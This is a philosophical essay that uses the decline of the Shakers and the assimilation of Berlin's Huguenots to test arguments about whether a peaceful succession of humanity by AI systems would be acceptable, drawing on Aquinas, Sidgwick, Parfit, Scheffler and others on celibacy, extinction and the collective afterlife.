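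Church leaders fought the change from French to German. To them French was the language of the forefathers who had given up their country for their faith, and they feared that the colony would eventually lose its legal privileges if it held services in German. Strasburg's school rules of 1753 required the master to punish children who spoke German in front of him. The policy drove people away. Many Huguenots could no longer follow a French sermon, and Böhm found that they left for German Reformed churches, which shared their faith and preached in German.

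The written records were the last to change to German. The consistory, the council that ran Berlin's French church, switched its minutes to German in 1852, and the registers of baptisms, marriages and deaths followed in 1896.

In the Bavarian town of Erlangen, 38 of the 47 men with French names who married between 1790 and 1819 chose wives with German names. The French school closed in 1817, and church services changed to German in 1822. Only Huguenots made gloves there until 1814, and some French terms for glove-making stayed in use until the twentieth century.

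The Prussian state abolished the colony as a legal body in 1809. Leaders of the French Church in Berlin sent the government a memorandum, which *Nous nous soumettons sans répliques à la volonté du meilleur des Rois…* prints for the first time. They professed obedience to the king but intended to keep governing themselves by the rules of the Reformed Churches of France.

The Berlin Huguenots have not entirely ended as a religious group, because their congregation still exists. But its worship had changed long before 1809. *Huguenot Church Services*, a museum guide, describes the original form, in which the congregation sang only psalms, in unison and in French, and church rules banned the organ. The Berlin church installed an organ in 1753 and added hymns in 1791. Since members of a living tradition also change it, an outsider who changes what a group left behind has not necessarily betrayed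 it.

### Keeping the products and living the life

Preserving what a group's members made or knew how to make is different from continuing their way of life, which requires people who still live by it, bring in newcomers and decide for themselves what to change.

The Shakers worshipped God through labour and craftsmanship, as Smithsonian magazine's *There Are Only Two Shakers Left in the World* explains. A cabinetmaker today may have the design and the skill to copy a Shaker chair perfectly without sharing the Shakers' religious reason for making it.

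Some cases fall in between. Moore's singers perform in the Shaker manner, but for an audience. In 1689 Frederick William's son founded a school in Berlin for the children of Huguenot refugees. It still teaches in French, but it is now an ordinary public school whose pupils need no connection with the Huguenots.

Preserving something can also conflict with continuing it. A curator wants a Shaker broom to stay exactly as it was, but the Shakers were keen inventors and would have changed it if they had thought of a better one. Something similar happened to written French in the village of Battin, where the church's record-keepers still ended certain words in "y" in 1807, although the French Academy's dictionary had recommended "i" since 1740. Böhm suggests that French became old-fashioned in such places because nobody used it in daily life any more, though she had not yet compared these records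 with ones from France.

The disanalogy argument relies on a surviving population that took up what each group left. In both cases, the survivors took up many of the group's products but only a little of its way of life. A critic who says that the Shakers live on in the rest of us therefore claims too much. A successionist would also claim too much by calling an AI system trained on human writing a continuation of human life just because it had received humanity's works.

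### Whether values passed on

People often say that a group's values passed to those around it. This is true only if those outsiders hold the values now, and hold them at least partly because of the group.

The Shakers believed in the equality of the sexes, pacifism and simplicity. Most Americans now accept that women can lead, but campaigns for women's suffrage and legal equality did far more to persuade them than the Shakers did. The United States has not become pacifist. Simplicity seems the most likely of the three values to have passed to outsiders, since many people admire Shaker design, but a collector who fills a house with expensive Shaker furniture has adopted the style without the value.

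The Huguenots are no easier to cite as an example. Frederick William belonged to the Reformed Church before they arrived, although most of his subjects were Lutheran, so he did not learn his sympathy for their religion from them. He also wanted taxpayers, soldiers and craftsmen, and in February 1686 he began to turn away unskilled Huguenots. Some Lutheran and Catholic locals refused even to buy from the newcomers. Hornung cites a 1751 list of 46 trades that the Huguenots had brought to Brandenburg. A writer compiled it on the king's orders and may have flattered royal policy, but it gives a fair idea of what the Prussians welcomed.

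Heirs are not always wrong to take only what suits them. For example, nobody should regret that Strasburg's rule about punishing children for speaking German did not survive.

Values that outsiders already share with a group may matter more than values they take up from it. A Huguenot in Berlin who cared about Reformed worship could expect it to continue in the German Reformed churches, whether or not anyone there had learned it from the French. This helps the critic, because the surviving population was valuable to the Huguenots even where it inherited nothing from them. It also changes what the critic should ask of a successor to humanity. If people took comfort in knowing that others would go on caring about the same things, a good archive of what humanity cared about would not provide that comfort.

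### What went missing even with heirs present

Much of these groups' culture still disappeared. Besides standard French, the Huguenot refugees brought Occitan, Walloon and other regional languages and dialects to Brandenburg, and their descendants stopped speaking these. Böhm counts the decline of French as the loss of a distinctive part of their cultural identity. Most Shaker songs survive mainly on paper. These losses happened even though the groups' neighbours were numerous, literate and sometimes very interested, so a surviving population makes the end of a group less bad but doesn't prevent all loss.

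A successionist can make good use of the Shaker example. If people accept the end of the Shakers even though hardly anyone will go on living as they did, it is hard to argue that the ending is acceptable because outsiders carried on the Shaker life. It seems acceptable more because members were free to choose that life and other people were free to decline it.

The critic's best reply is that other people kept another version of what each group took with it. When French faded in Brandenburg, millions of people in France still spoke it. Reformed churches carried on in Switzerland, Scotland and the Netherlands, and Catholic monks and nuns still live in celibacy and share their property. After the last human death, no other people would be left to keep another version of anything. Spoken French, hymns and shared meals would all stop unless whatever came next took them up for its own reasons.

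## Why an ending open to some people may not be open to all

Christian writers faced the problem of humanity ending long before AI, because the Church praised lifelong virginity and anyone could ask what would happen if everybody chose it. People later asked the Shakers the same question. The most common answer, which is the oldest form of the disanalogy argument, is that some people may go without children because others will have them.

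Siricius, the bishop of Rome in the late fourth century, honoured virgins more highly than married people but admitted that virgins would not exist without marriage, as *Marriage, Celibacy, and the Hierarchy of Merit in the Jovinian Controversy* recounts.

### A duty that falls on the multitude

Thomas Aquinas worked this point out in the thirteenth century. *Whether virginity is unlawful?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, begins with an objection. God told people to eat, which preserves the individual, and to increase and multiply, which preserves the species. Refusing all food would be a sin against one's own good, so refusing ever to have children looks like a sin against the good of the species.

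Aquinas replies that the commands to eat and to have children bind people differently. Each person must eat to stay alive. Having children is a duty of the whole human multitude, and a multitude meets its duties by dividing them among its members. In an army, some soldiers keep watch, others carry the standard and others fight. The army needs all these tasks done, but no one soldier could do them all.

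Aquinas thinks a monk who devotes himself to prayer is not shirking a duty, because the multitude needs to advance spiritually as well as to multiply. Celibacy is therefore permissible only if other people have children and the celibate uses the freedom well. The Shakers could claim to meet both conditions, but a childless last generation could not, however well it spent its time, because nobody else would be having children.

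In *Arguments against Perpetual Continence, with Replies*, from his *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas also considers an opponent who argues that if continence is good for one man, it is better for many and best of all for everyone, and the human race would then die out. Aquinas denies that continence becomes better as more people practise it. An eye is better than a foot, but an animal without feet is defective, and so would be a human race made up entirely of contemplatives.

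He does not discuss what happens if too few people take up one of the jobs. When no soldier volunteers to keep watch, a commander orders someone to do it. Perhaps, in the same way, the duty to have children would fall on particular people if the population were dwindling. Few people today would accept that they had such a duty, but they could still think it bad for the species to end, because an outcome can be bad even if nobody may be forced to prevent it.

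### Sidgwick's bridge

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reached a similar position without the theology. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he concluded that under utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall, it could be right to break a rule that one wants nearly everyone else to keep. An army walking over a bridge might break it, but nobody would say that a single traveller tends to destroy it by crossing.

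Sidgwick's main example is celibacy. He writes that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view". Yet ordinary morality allows anyone to stay celibate for their own happiness. He thinks this is only because nobody fears that too many people will do the same.

Allowing some people to stay childless because others will have children seems to conflict with Kant's principle that an action is right only if the agent could want everybody to follow its rule. Sidgwick's solution is to include the expectation about other people in the rule. The celibate's rule becomes something like "have no children if you believe that enough other people will have them". Everybody could safely adopt that rule as long as their beliefs were accurate, because the permission would lapse if too many people abstained. Sidgwick admits that a mistaken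 belief could do serious harm. The rule does not permit people to stay childless if they know they are the last generation.

He is much more reluctant to make the same allowance for lying. People would still want to marry if everyone agreed that celibacy is permissible, because that wish does not come from a moral belief. But people are reluctant to lie partly because they believe it is wrong, and that reluctance would fade if everyone agreed that people could lie when they liked.

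So Sidgwick's tolerance of celibacy depends on how people happen to behave, and he limits it to "the present age at least". When he wrote, Britain's population was growing fast, and the usual worry was that people had too many children. Contraception has since made it much easier to marry without having any, so the impulse he relied on now gives less assurance that people will have children, although whether everyone would ever abstain is a separate question.

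### Augustine's welcome for universal celibacy

Around the year 400, some people complained that the human race would have no future if all men gave up sex. Augustine, the bishop of Hippo in North Africa, replied that he wished they all would, provided they did it out of love and sincere faith. He believed the City of God would then fill much faster and the world would end sooner. He thought St Paul had wanted the same thing, and concluded that only people who could not control themselves ought to marry.

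Augustine would have welcomed an ending with no surviving population on earth, but he is not a counterexample to the disanalogy argument, because he did not think the last birth would be the end of human life. He expected the City of God, the community of the saved, to live with God for ever. The people who gave up having children hoped to belong to it, along with believers from every earlier age.

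The Shakers believed that Christ's kingdom had already come, so they too may have drawn more comfort from their faith than from knowing that other people would go on having children. This complicates any argument based on what made their ending acceptable, because the members accepted it for reasons that most outsiders reject. Outsiders may accept it because other people go on having children.

Like Augustine, successionists can contemplate the last human birth calmly if they expect something better to follow. But Augustine expected the same human beings who had died to live again, whereas separately built AI systems would be different beings. Both positions also depend heavily on a belief about what will follow. A Christian who stopped believing in the resurrection would have to reconsider universal celibacy, and a successionist who came to doubt that machines could be conscious would have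 to reconsider replacing humanity with them.

### From each person to everyone

The inference that Aquinas rejected is an example of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each member of a group is true of the group as a whole. One spectator at a football match can see better by standing up, but if everyone stands up, most see no better than before. In the same way, even if each person may remain childless, it does not follow that everyone may do so together. Even if it is acceptable for any one sect or people to end, it also does not follow that it is acceptable for all of them to end.

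If the inference is a fallacy, its conclusion doesn't follow, but it might still be true, because what holds for each member of a group sometimes holds for the whole. If every brick in a wall is red, the wall is red, and if each person may refuse to gamble, everybody may refuse together. The critic has to explain why childlessness is different, usually by appealing to a threshold.

Suppose Sidgwick's bridge can carry 100 soldiers. The first 100 do no damage, and the next one brings it down. Similarly, a population can survive with many childless members until there are too few births for it to recover.

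Thresholds make it hard to say who is responsible. If a whole generation has no children, each member can truthfully say that one more baby would not have saved the species. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that this kind of excuse is a mistake. He imagines torturers who each make an imperceptible difference to the pain of a thousand victims but together make it severe, and he concludes that they act very wrongly. A critic of universal childlessness can therefore blame what people do together without finding one person whose decision was fatal. But torture has victims, and it is much less clear who the victims of universal childlessness would be.

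Other losses grow gradually as communities disappear. Suppose, using an invented number, that each surviving community independently has a 0.1 probability of keeping a particular piece of knowledge, such as the recipe for a dye. The chance that at least one of n communities keeps it is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Surviving communities | Chance that the knowledge survives | Drop in that chance if one of them ends |
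|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99997 | 0.000003 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | – |

When one community out of a hundred ends, the chance of survival falls by about three in a million. When the only remaining community ends, it falls by one in ten, roughly 34,000 times as much, although the communities are exactly alike. All the historical precedents are early endings, in which other communities remained, and someone who had seen only those would badly underestimate how much the last ending reduces the chance of survival.

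The illustration exaggerates the safety of large numbers, because real communities share many dangers and tend to give up the same skills at about the same time. The zero in the bottom row also depends on the assumption that only people can keep knowledge. If AI systems had a 0.9 probability of keeping the recipe whatever happened to people, the recipe would be more likely to survive with machines alone than with ten human communities and no machines. A critic could correctly reply that nobody would be dyeing cloth any more, but that would be a loss of the practice rather than the knowledge.

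### The last one per cent

Parfit makes the largest claim about a threshold. He compares peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone, and argues that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. One per cent of today's population would be about 80 million people, who could have children and rebuild.

Parfit thinks the loss of all future generations would be enormous because human history may have only just begun. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. If 5,000 years of civilisation and the billion years to come were squeezed into a single day, the 5,000 years would take up less than half a second.

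He expects two quite different groups to agree with him. Utilitarians will care about the happiness the future could contain. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they can expect the greatest achievements to lie in the future.

Parfit says that Sidgwick, too, regarded the destruction of mankind as the greatest conceivable crime. But the sentence in *The Methods of Ethics* is about people refusing to have children, without any killing, so Sidgwick's case is closer to peaceful succession than a violent extinction would be. Deaths alone can't explain what is special about extinction, because everyone now alive will die anyway. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) says the key difference seems to be that others normally survive the people who die, and he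 asks why that should matter.

Removing the killing from Parfit's comparison helps to separate the deaths from the extinction. In one world, people have children much as they do now. In a second, 99 per cent of people have none, and in a third, nobody has any. Nobody dies early in any of these worlds. Trisel (2004) estimates in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* that humanity would be gone in 110 to 120 years if everyone stopped having children. If 99 per cent stopped, a small population would remain at that point and could grow again.

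On Parfit's reasoning, the difference between a few births and none is still immense, because with none the same billion years of human life would be lost. Whenever a group has ended in the past, people elsewhere have continued to have children. However, many people will find this version much less horrifying than the wars in Parfit's original example, which suggests that much of their reaction to that example is to the killing. The rest may be a reason to object to peaceful succession, but only if it is bad for future people never to exist, or if their absence makes the world worse in some other way.

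### If the successors were happier

Sidgwick's verdict that a universal refusal to have children would be a terrible crime depends on human happiness being superior to that of other animals, as he said people commonly believed. If other animals were just as happy as people, and more of them could live on the land people left, a utilitarian would have much less to regret.

Some philosophers would not much regret human extinction. Mogensen cites Paul Taylor, who wrote that the rest of the living world would probably greet it with a hearty "Good riddance!" Taylor was not a utilitarian, but someone who follows Sidgwick's reasoning could reach a similar conclusion if they think the suffering humans cause other animals far outweighs humans' own enjoyment of life.

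A successionist can accept everything Sidgwick says about celibacy, with AI systems in place of animals. If those systems would be happier than humans, their happiness could make up for what the missing people would have enjoyed. Mogensen counts every being whose interests matter morally, human or not, towards the value of the future. He notes that digital minds, which could be copied easily, might make that value extremely high or extremely low.

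This is a good reply to a utilitarian critic, but incomplete. Happy machines alone do not remove the loss, because a world could contain both happy machines and happy people. The successionist also has to show that people's presence would reduce the machines' happiness.

Suppose human beings use r units of scarce resources and get h units of happiness from each, while machines would get m units from each. Handing the resources to the machines then changes total happiness by r(m − h). This is a gain only if m is larger than h, so Shiller's case for replacement depends on his claim that artificial lives would use resources more efficiently. But if there were more resources than the machines could use, ending humanity would free nothing they needed, and the world would lose rh units of happiness.

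If resources were scarce and m were much larger than h, Sidgwick's reasoning would instead count against having more human children, since each would use resources that could support more happiness elsewhere. Some readers will take this as a reason to welcome succession and others as a reason to doubt utilitarianism.

Aquinas had a different objection to universal celibacy, which is harder to answer by pointing to happy machines. He thought a spirit better than a body, but he held that a universe of spirits alone would be less perfect than one that also contained bodies. By the same reasoning, a world containing only AI systems would not necessarily be best, even if each AI system were better than each human being. Assuming that it would be is another fallacy of composition, this time by the successionist. Shiller partly accepts this point when he allows that a few human communities might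 continue for the sake of diversity.

A critic might instead say that humanity itself has value, apart from how well its members' lives go. The disagreement would then be about whether anything could replace that value. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* rejects views that add such a value to the welfare of future lives, despite their initial appeal.

### Denying that the species must continue

Sidgwick's "greatest of conceivable crimes" is a crime only if people ought to keep humanity going, or at least have a strong moral reason to. Several philosophers deny that people have such a reason. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity ends.

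Toby Handfield explains in *A good exit* that some generation must be the last, since the stars will eventually go out and leave too little energy for life. Its members will probably suffer because much of what people work for needs later generations to carry it on, and their work of this kind will come to a halt. Lenman compares their misfortune to that of a couple who had planned on having children and find that they can't. Delaying extinction only passes this misfortune to a later generation.

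Lenman thinks people have reason to care about extinction, but that this reason comes from their own attachments. They want successors who will think about them and their work. He considers this wish ordinary and often admirable, like the wish for children, but thinks it should give way if the successors would suffer badly.

The obvious objection to Lenman's conclusion is that a later ending adds generations as well as postponing the last one. If humanity ends in the year 20000 instead of 2200, hundreds of generations will have lived in between, and many of their members may have been very glad to be alive. Lenman's conclusion requires that these extra happy lives do not themselves make the longer history better.

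Melinda Roberts defends a view that would support him. Her paper *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that makes everyone who takes it better off but also infertile. Roberts supposes that if many people refuse the pill, everyone now alive has a well-being of 8, and a great many later people have 10. If everyone takes it, the living have 10 and there are no later people. Jeff McMahan thinks that universal use of the pill would make things worse, and the only people who could lose by it are those who would never exist.

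Roberts agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that a happy life benefits the person who has it. But she thinks McMahan has not shown that never existing is a loss that counts morally. In her view, a loss can count against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. A child who lives in avoidable misery meets that condition, but one who would have been happy but is never conceived does not. On this view, parents must do well by any children they have, but they have no duty to have children.

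If Roberts is right, permission to be childless can extend from each person to everyone, at least so far as the missing children are concerned. On her view, children who never exist add nothing to the case against an outcome, however many there are. McMahan's supporters will say that this gives the wrong answer about the pill, because it implies that a modest gain for the living could be worth the loss of the whole human future. That seems to me the hardest consequence of her view to accept, though it doesn't prove the view false.

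In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) applies contractualism, which holds roughly that an act is wrong if people could not reasonably accept any principle that allows it. She considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain or death, and traumatise people. She argues that a contractualist can appeal only to the last two. A gentle ending might avoid pain and early death, but the prospect of being the last people could still cause distress.

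On these views, humanity's end would not be wrong merely because nobody was left to produce the next generation. This helps the precedent argument, because it means the permissibility of Shaker celibacy never depended on other people having children. But the Shakers may still have needed other people in other ways, since somebody has to look after the old.

Handfield argues that people have a reason to delay the end of humanity even if they have no duty to create happy people. A generation that is about to be the last would be better off if another followed it and carried on its projects. The extra generation might then be the last, but it would have little ground to complain about the delay, because its members would not otherwise have existed. So the living always have this reason to put off the end. The reason is weaker, though, for people who have no projects that need successors, and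 it disappears if they would gladly be last.

Cholbi disputes Lenman's claim that extinction is bad only from the point of view of particular generations. He argues that someone who judges the future impersonally, by its consequences, has at least as much reason to hope that humanity will continue.

Someone can also think that more happy lives do not make the world better and still want humanity to go on. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that it would be a shame if an exciting story stopped while important work was incomplete. Its main example is science, which went from discovering cells to editing genes in a few centuries and has much left to discover. When a small group ends, other people can take over its part of that work. AI systems could presumably take over science from humanity as well, so this is an argument against peaceful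 succession only if it matters that humans continue the work.

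## What the last members of a group could still rely on

When Sister June Carpenter catalogued the Shaker library, she could expect researchers to use her work after her death, and probably after the death of every other Shaker. A librarian in the last decades of humanity could not expect anyone to use their work after humanity ended, except perhaps machines. Much of what people do makes sense partly because others will live after them, so the last human generation might lack some of the reasons for doing things that the last members of a sect still have.

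### A world with no early deaths and no births

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses "collective afterlife" to mean the continued life of other people after one's own death. He does not believe in a personal afterlife and writes mainly for people who share that view. Since they usually take the collective afterlife for granted, he imagines it gone to test how much it matters to them.

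Scheffler first supposes that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Most people would be horrified, but partly because the asteroid would kill their friends and children. He therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humans have become infertile and nobody has given birth for over 25 years. In this infertility scenario, everyone alive can still live to old age, and the only difference from ordinary life is that no one will come after them.

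Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about them. Cancer research is one example, because a cure may take decades to find and would do most of its good over a long period afterwards. Novelists and scholars would lose their future readers. People who keep up a tradition, or work for the good of their nation, would know that the tradition or nation was about to end anyway. Scheffler also takes seriously James's suggestion that even food, sex, music and nature would lose much of their appeal, though he is less sure of this.

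At the end of the world, people would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship might become more important than ever. Scheffler is unsure whether board games would still matter. Monopoly would be no more pointless than it was before, but the fun of a pointless game may depend on having serious activities to take a break from.

All of this is guesswork, as Scheffler admits, and a novelist's guesses are not evidence. But the scenario is a closer test of peaceful succession than Parfit's wars, because nobody kills anyone. The infertility is unwanted and takes people by surprise, though, whereas peaceful succession could be voluntary and take generations. James's world will also have no successors. In a footnote, Scheffler imagines a new species of nonhuman persons appearing just as humans die out. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their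 history related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good as human survival.

Surprise matters because people who have planned for a long human future would naturally be upset to lose it. Perhaps a generation that had always known it was the last would mind no more than we mind being mortal. Scheffler replies that such people would probably lack confidence in the value of their activities from the start. He offers little argument for this, but Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* gives a reason to think he may be right. Altshuler argues that people's projects are already adapted to mortality. One person can do so little in a lifetime that it makes sense to join work that others will continue. A last generation could look for projects that fit into its own lifetime, but it could not cope with mortality in the usual way, by handing on its work.

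### What outlives the last Shaker

The last Shaker will be better placed in almost every respect. There will be patients to benefit if she gives money to cancer research, and readers if she writes a history of the village. She could teach Shaker songs to an outsider such as the musician Chris Moore. She could also campaign for peace, a Shaker cause that others have always shared.

A last surviving Shaker could not expect anyone to go on living as a Shaker. If that were all she cared about, she would be in much the same position as the last human generation. But few people care about only one thing. Even a devout member of a sect usually has a nephew, a favourite charity or a garden that somebody else will enjoy. Assimilated Huguenots had even more to rely on, since many had grandchildren.

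Some critics doubt that later readers and pupils matter so much. In a reply to Scheffler, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote that producing a marvellous painting could be enormously satisfying even if hardly anyone would live to see it. Altshuler answers by imagining Frankfurt alone with a quill and a scroll on an island that will sink shortly after his death. He doubts that Frankfurt would spend his time writing replies to Scheffler. People can find philosophy interesting for its own sake and still need an audience to do the hard work of writing it down.

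The island example removes living readers as well as future ones, so it does not show that the audience has to come later. An artist in the infertility scenario would still have an audience for decades. Altshuler suspects that people also want approval to last, because lasting approval helps them tell good work from work that is merely in fashion. This seems true of some artists and scholars, but a cook or a nurse needs the approval of later generations much less.

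### Two losses at once

Scheffler argues from his scenario that people stay calm about the fact that everyone now alive will die, but would regard the absence of future people as a catastrophe. He infers that, in this respect, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to them than their own survival.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, objects that the infertility scenario contains two losses and that Scheffler blames only one of them. People in James's novel have no successors, but they are also going to die after an ordinary lifespan. Hiller compares them with a traveller who sets off across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Either kind of fruit is enough to survive on. He gives the possible outcomes illustrative values:

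| What the traveller has | Value |
|---|---|
| Apples and oranges | 110 |
| Oranges only | 100 |
| Apples only | 100 |
| Neither | 0 |

If the apples go bad first, the traveller loses 10. If the oranges then go bad too, the traveller loses another 100. The losses would be reversed if the oranges had gone bad first, so this doesn't show that oranges are worth ten times as much as apples. Similarly, people may be calm about their own deaths because humanity will go on, and they might be calm about the end of humanity if they themselves could live as long as humanity would have.

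Scheffler does make a more direct comparison when he asks whether you would rather die sooner and have humanity survive, or live longer as the only person left on Earth. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation. Since many people would do so only to avoid the loneliness, he adds a variant suggested by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, in which you live to old age and humanity ends only when you die. Anyone who still chose to die sooner would be giving up some years of life for humanity's future, which is impressive but much less than giving up the indefinitely long life that Hiller has in mind.

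Hiller has a good objection to Scheffler's claim about strangers, but it does not weaken the contrast between the end of a group and the end of humanity. The last Shaker and the last human generation will all die, so in Hiller's terms they have all lost their apples. The Shaker still has the oranges, because other people will live on. Hiller's example also helps explain how the end of humanity could be far worse for its last members than the end of the Shakers is for theirs, although each involves only one more loss.

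He also gives a reason not to trust the novel too much. James's characters hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age, which helps break down their society. Part of the catastrophe therefore comes from a practical fear, and might not happen if people could count on being cared for.

### Other things worth doing

Even if people would despair in the infertility scenario, they might be wrong to. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman describes an artist carving an ice sculpture to be exhibited for one evening. It will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph it. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much, so Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to decide that it was now worth less.

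Timmerman argues that most people's work, like the sculpture, mainly benefits people who are already alive. Those who work for the distant future could switch to something else. A cancer researcher, for example, could take a well-paid job and give money to charities that save children's lives, and might do more good that way. People would also no longer need to save resources for later generations, so they could live more comfortably. He concludes that the loss of the collective afterlife need not make most people's lives worse overall.

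He still thinks it would be right to lament it. In his comparison, a family studies art for years before a trip to Paris, and the Louvre burns down the night before their visit. They fill the time with bicycle tours and the Eiffel Tower, and end up having a better holiday than they had planned. They can be glad about the holiday and still be sorry about the Louvre. People in the infertility scenario could likewise be sorry that the world will contain much less good than they had expected, and that they will never have the children they had planned their lives around.

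This reply is strong for the first few decades but weakens after that. Timmerman assumes that society holds together, that most people have many years left and that the world starts out about as populous as it is now. He grants that there would be fewer projects of this kind as the population fell. Once only a few thousand old people remained, there would be no poor children to save. The last Shaker, by contrast, can still send money to a children's hospital.

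Critics of succession can also overstate their case by claiming that the last people's lives would be worthless because nobody came after them. In a review of Scheffler's lectures for Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston points out that this reasoning would make every human life worthless. Humanity will end eventually, so if a life is worthwhile only when worthwhile lives follow it, the last people's lives would fail the test. Their parents' lives would then fail too, and so on back to the first human beings. Johnston calls this a Ponzi scheme, because each generation's value depends on a later one and the last generation has no successors. Scheffler does not require humanity to last for ever, and thinks a long and indefinite future is enough. But Johnston is surely right that eating with friends or hearing a good story can be worthwhile whatever happens later. If so, the last generation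 could have good lives, though probably with fewer kinds of good in them.

### One's own people or humanity

Scheffler thinks people care about the survival of humanity as such. The political philosopher Avner De-Shalit holds that they care about the future of their own community, because it carries on the ideas and values that make them who they are. If De-Shalit is right, the infertility scenario is terrible because it ends every community at once. A Parsi should then find the end of the Parsis about as bad as the end of humanity, and take little comfort in the survival of other people.

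Westerink (2020), in *Motivating future-oriented actions*, examines two answers that Scheffler could give and finds both too weak. The first is that people work on things like cancer research, which do not benefit any particular community. Westerink objects that some people's interest in curing cancer does not show what most people care about. The second is that the infertility scenario horrifies people even though none of their loved ones would die early. Westerink objects that the loss of every nation, tradition and family line could be enough to explain the horror.

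Westerink proposes a different test, in which the world has only two communities, sometimes rivals, and a meteorite is about to destroy one of them. Members of the doomed community can warn the other to flee. Westerink expects most people to prefer that the other community survives, and takes this as a sign that they identify with humanity as a whole. But anyone decent would warn people about a meteorite just to save their lives. In a better test, both communities would be infertile, and the members of one could restore the other's fertility but not their own. If they would be glad to do it, they must care about more than their own community.

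Johnston tries to weigh the two concerns against each other by imagining that he belongs to an infertile tribe that makes up half of humanity. If the tribe were destroyed now, the other half would repopulate the world and humanity would last for several more generations. He asks whether he would rather save the tribe and let humanity end sooner. He says he does not know, and suspects that people's answers would mostly reflect how they like to see themselves.

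Members of some shrinking groups have shown little of the apathy in James's novel, which suggests that they did not care only about their own community. April Baxter and Mac Imes must have known, when they joined the Shakers, that they might be among the last. Carpenter spent decades organising records for a community that was already tiny when she joined. The leaders of the Huguenot churches fought hard to keep French, but many ordinary members moved to a German church. The Parsis' decline causes real distress, and families have gone to court over who belongs, but this does not look much like apathy either.

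This test is imperfect because people who found a dwindling sect depressing would not join it. Most members also believed in life after death. Scheffler accepts that such a belief could protect people from despair at the end of humanity, so it could also protect them from despair at the end of a sect.

There is also evidence for De-Shalit's view. In the late nineteenth century the Crow people of the northern Great Plains lost the buffalo herds and had to settle on a reservation. Their chief Plenty Coups later told the writer Frank Linderman that his people's hearts fell to the ground and that "after this nothing happened". The Crow survived as a people, as did the rest of humanity, but he seems to describe the loss of purpose that Scheffler predicts. The Crow had lost their way of life quickly and under compulsion, and had few attractive alternatives, whereas Huguenots in Berlin could change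 languages over several generations while keeping their trades and much of their religion. The end of a community can be devastating, but it seems much easier to bear when its members can find a place in the world around them, and the last human generation would have no other people to join.

### Dying in a world that goes on

Hannah Arendt's idea of a "common world" helps describe what the last humans would be missing. In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt used the term for the lasting things and institutions that people share, which both connect and separate them, as a table does the people sitting around it. People are born into a common world that already exists, and they expect it to continue after they die.

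The common world consists of more than living people. *‘Humanity’* describes a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch, without knowing that earlier ones existed. The species survives, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. In Arendt's terms, these people never inherit a common world.

Jonathan Schell drew on Arendt in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war. He called extinction a "second death". Each person who died in the war would suffer an ordinary death, but humanity would die too, and with it the common world in which people remember the dead and new people are born. In the infertility scenario, the second death still happens even though everyone dies an ordinary death at an ordinary age.

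When the last Shaker dies, a small shared world will end inside a much larger one. A guide at the village will still be able to tell a visiting child who the Shakers were, and the child may find them admirable or very odd. After the last human dies, nobody will be left to hold any opinion of humanity. Schell's idea matters to people alive beforehand, even if nobody will be around afterward to suffer, because they can know the end is coming, and many of them will have spent their lives on things they hoped others would remember or use.

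### Who would look after the last people

Old people need food, medicine and help getting dressed. When a community is down to a few elderly members, doctors, roofers and ambulance drivers can still come from outside it. The last generation of humanity would have to do all this work itself, and sixty years after the last birth, its youngest members would be sixty.

A simple model shows how quickly the problem would grow. Suppose everyone works from 20 to 64, retires at 65 and dies at 85. In one version, annual births stay constant until they stop. In the other, births halve every thirty years before they stop, which is closer to the gradual decline successionists usually have in mind.

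| Years since the last birth | Workers per retired person, after steady births | Workers per retired person, after halving births |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.25 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 65 | 0 | 0 |

The first twenty years after births stopped would be fairly easy, because there would be fewer and fewer children to raise and teach. Later, many people would be fit enough to put off retirement. But by the eightieth year everyone would be over eighty. A slow decline in births avoids a sudden shock, but it leaves fewer workers for each retired person well before the last birth.

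Scheffler considers whether people fear the end of humanity only because they would lose support in old age. The youngest would have nobody to support them when they grew old, so they might be less willing to support their elders, and the problem would spread up through every generation. He agrees that this explains part of the horror. But if it were the whole explanation, he says, well-programmed "caregiver robots" would let people face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths, which he finds incredible.

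### Artificial company and artificial care

Shiller thinks artificial progeny could spare the last humans from loneliness. He mentions only company, but machines that could provide it could presumably also grow food, run hospitals and lift people out of bed. With enough of them, the zeros in the table would not matter. The people in James's novel would have less reason to hoard, and nobody would have to work at ninety.

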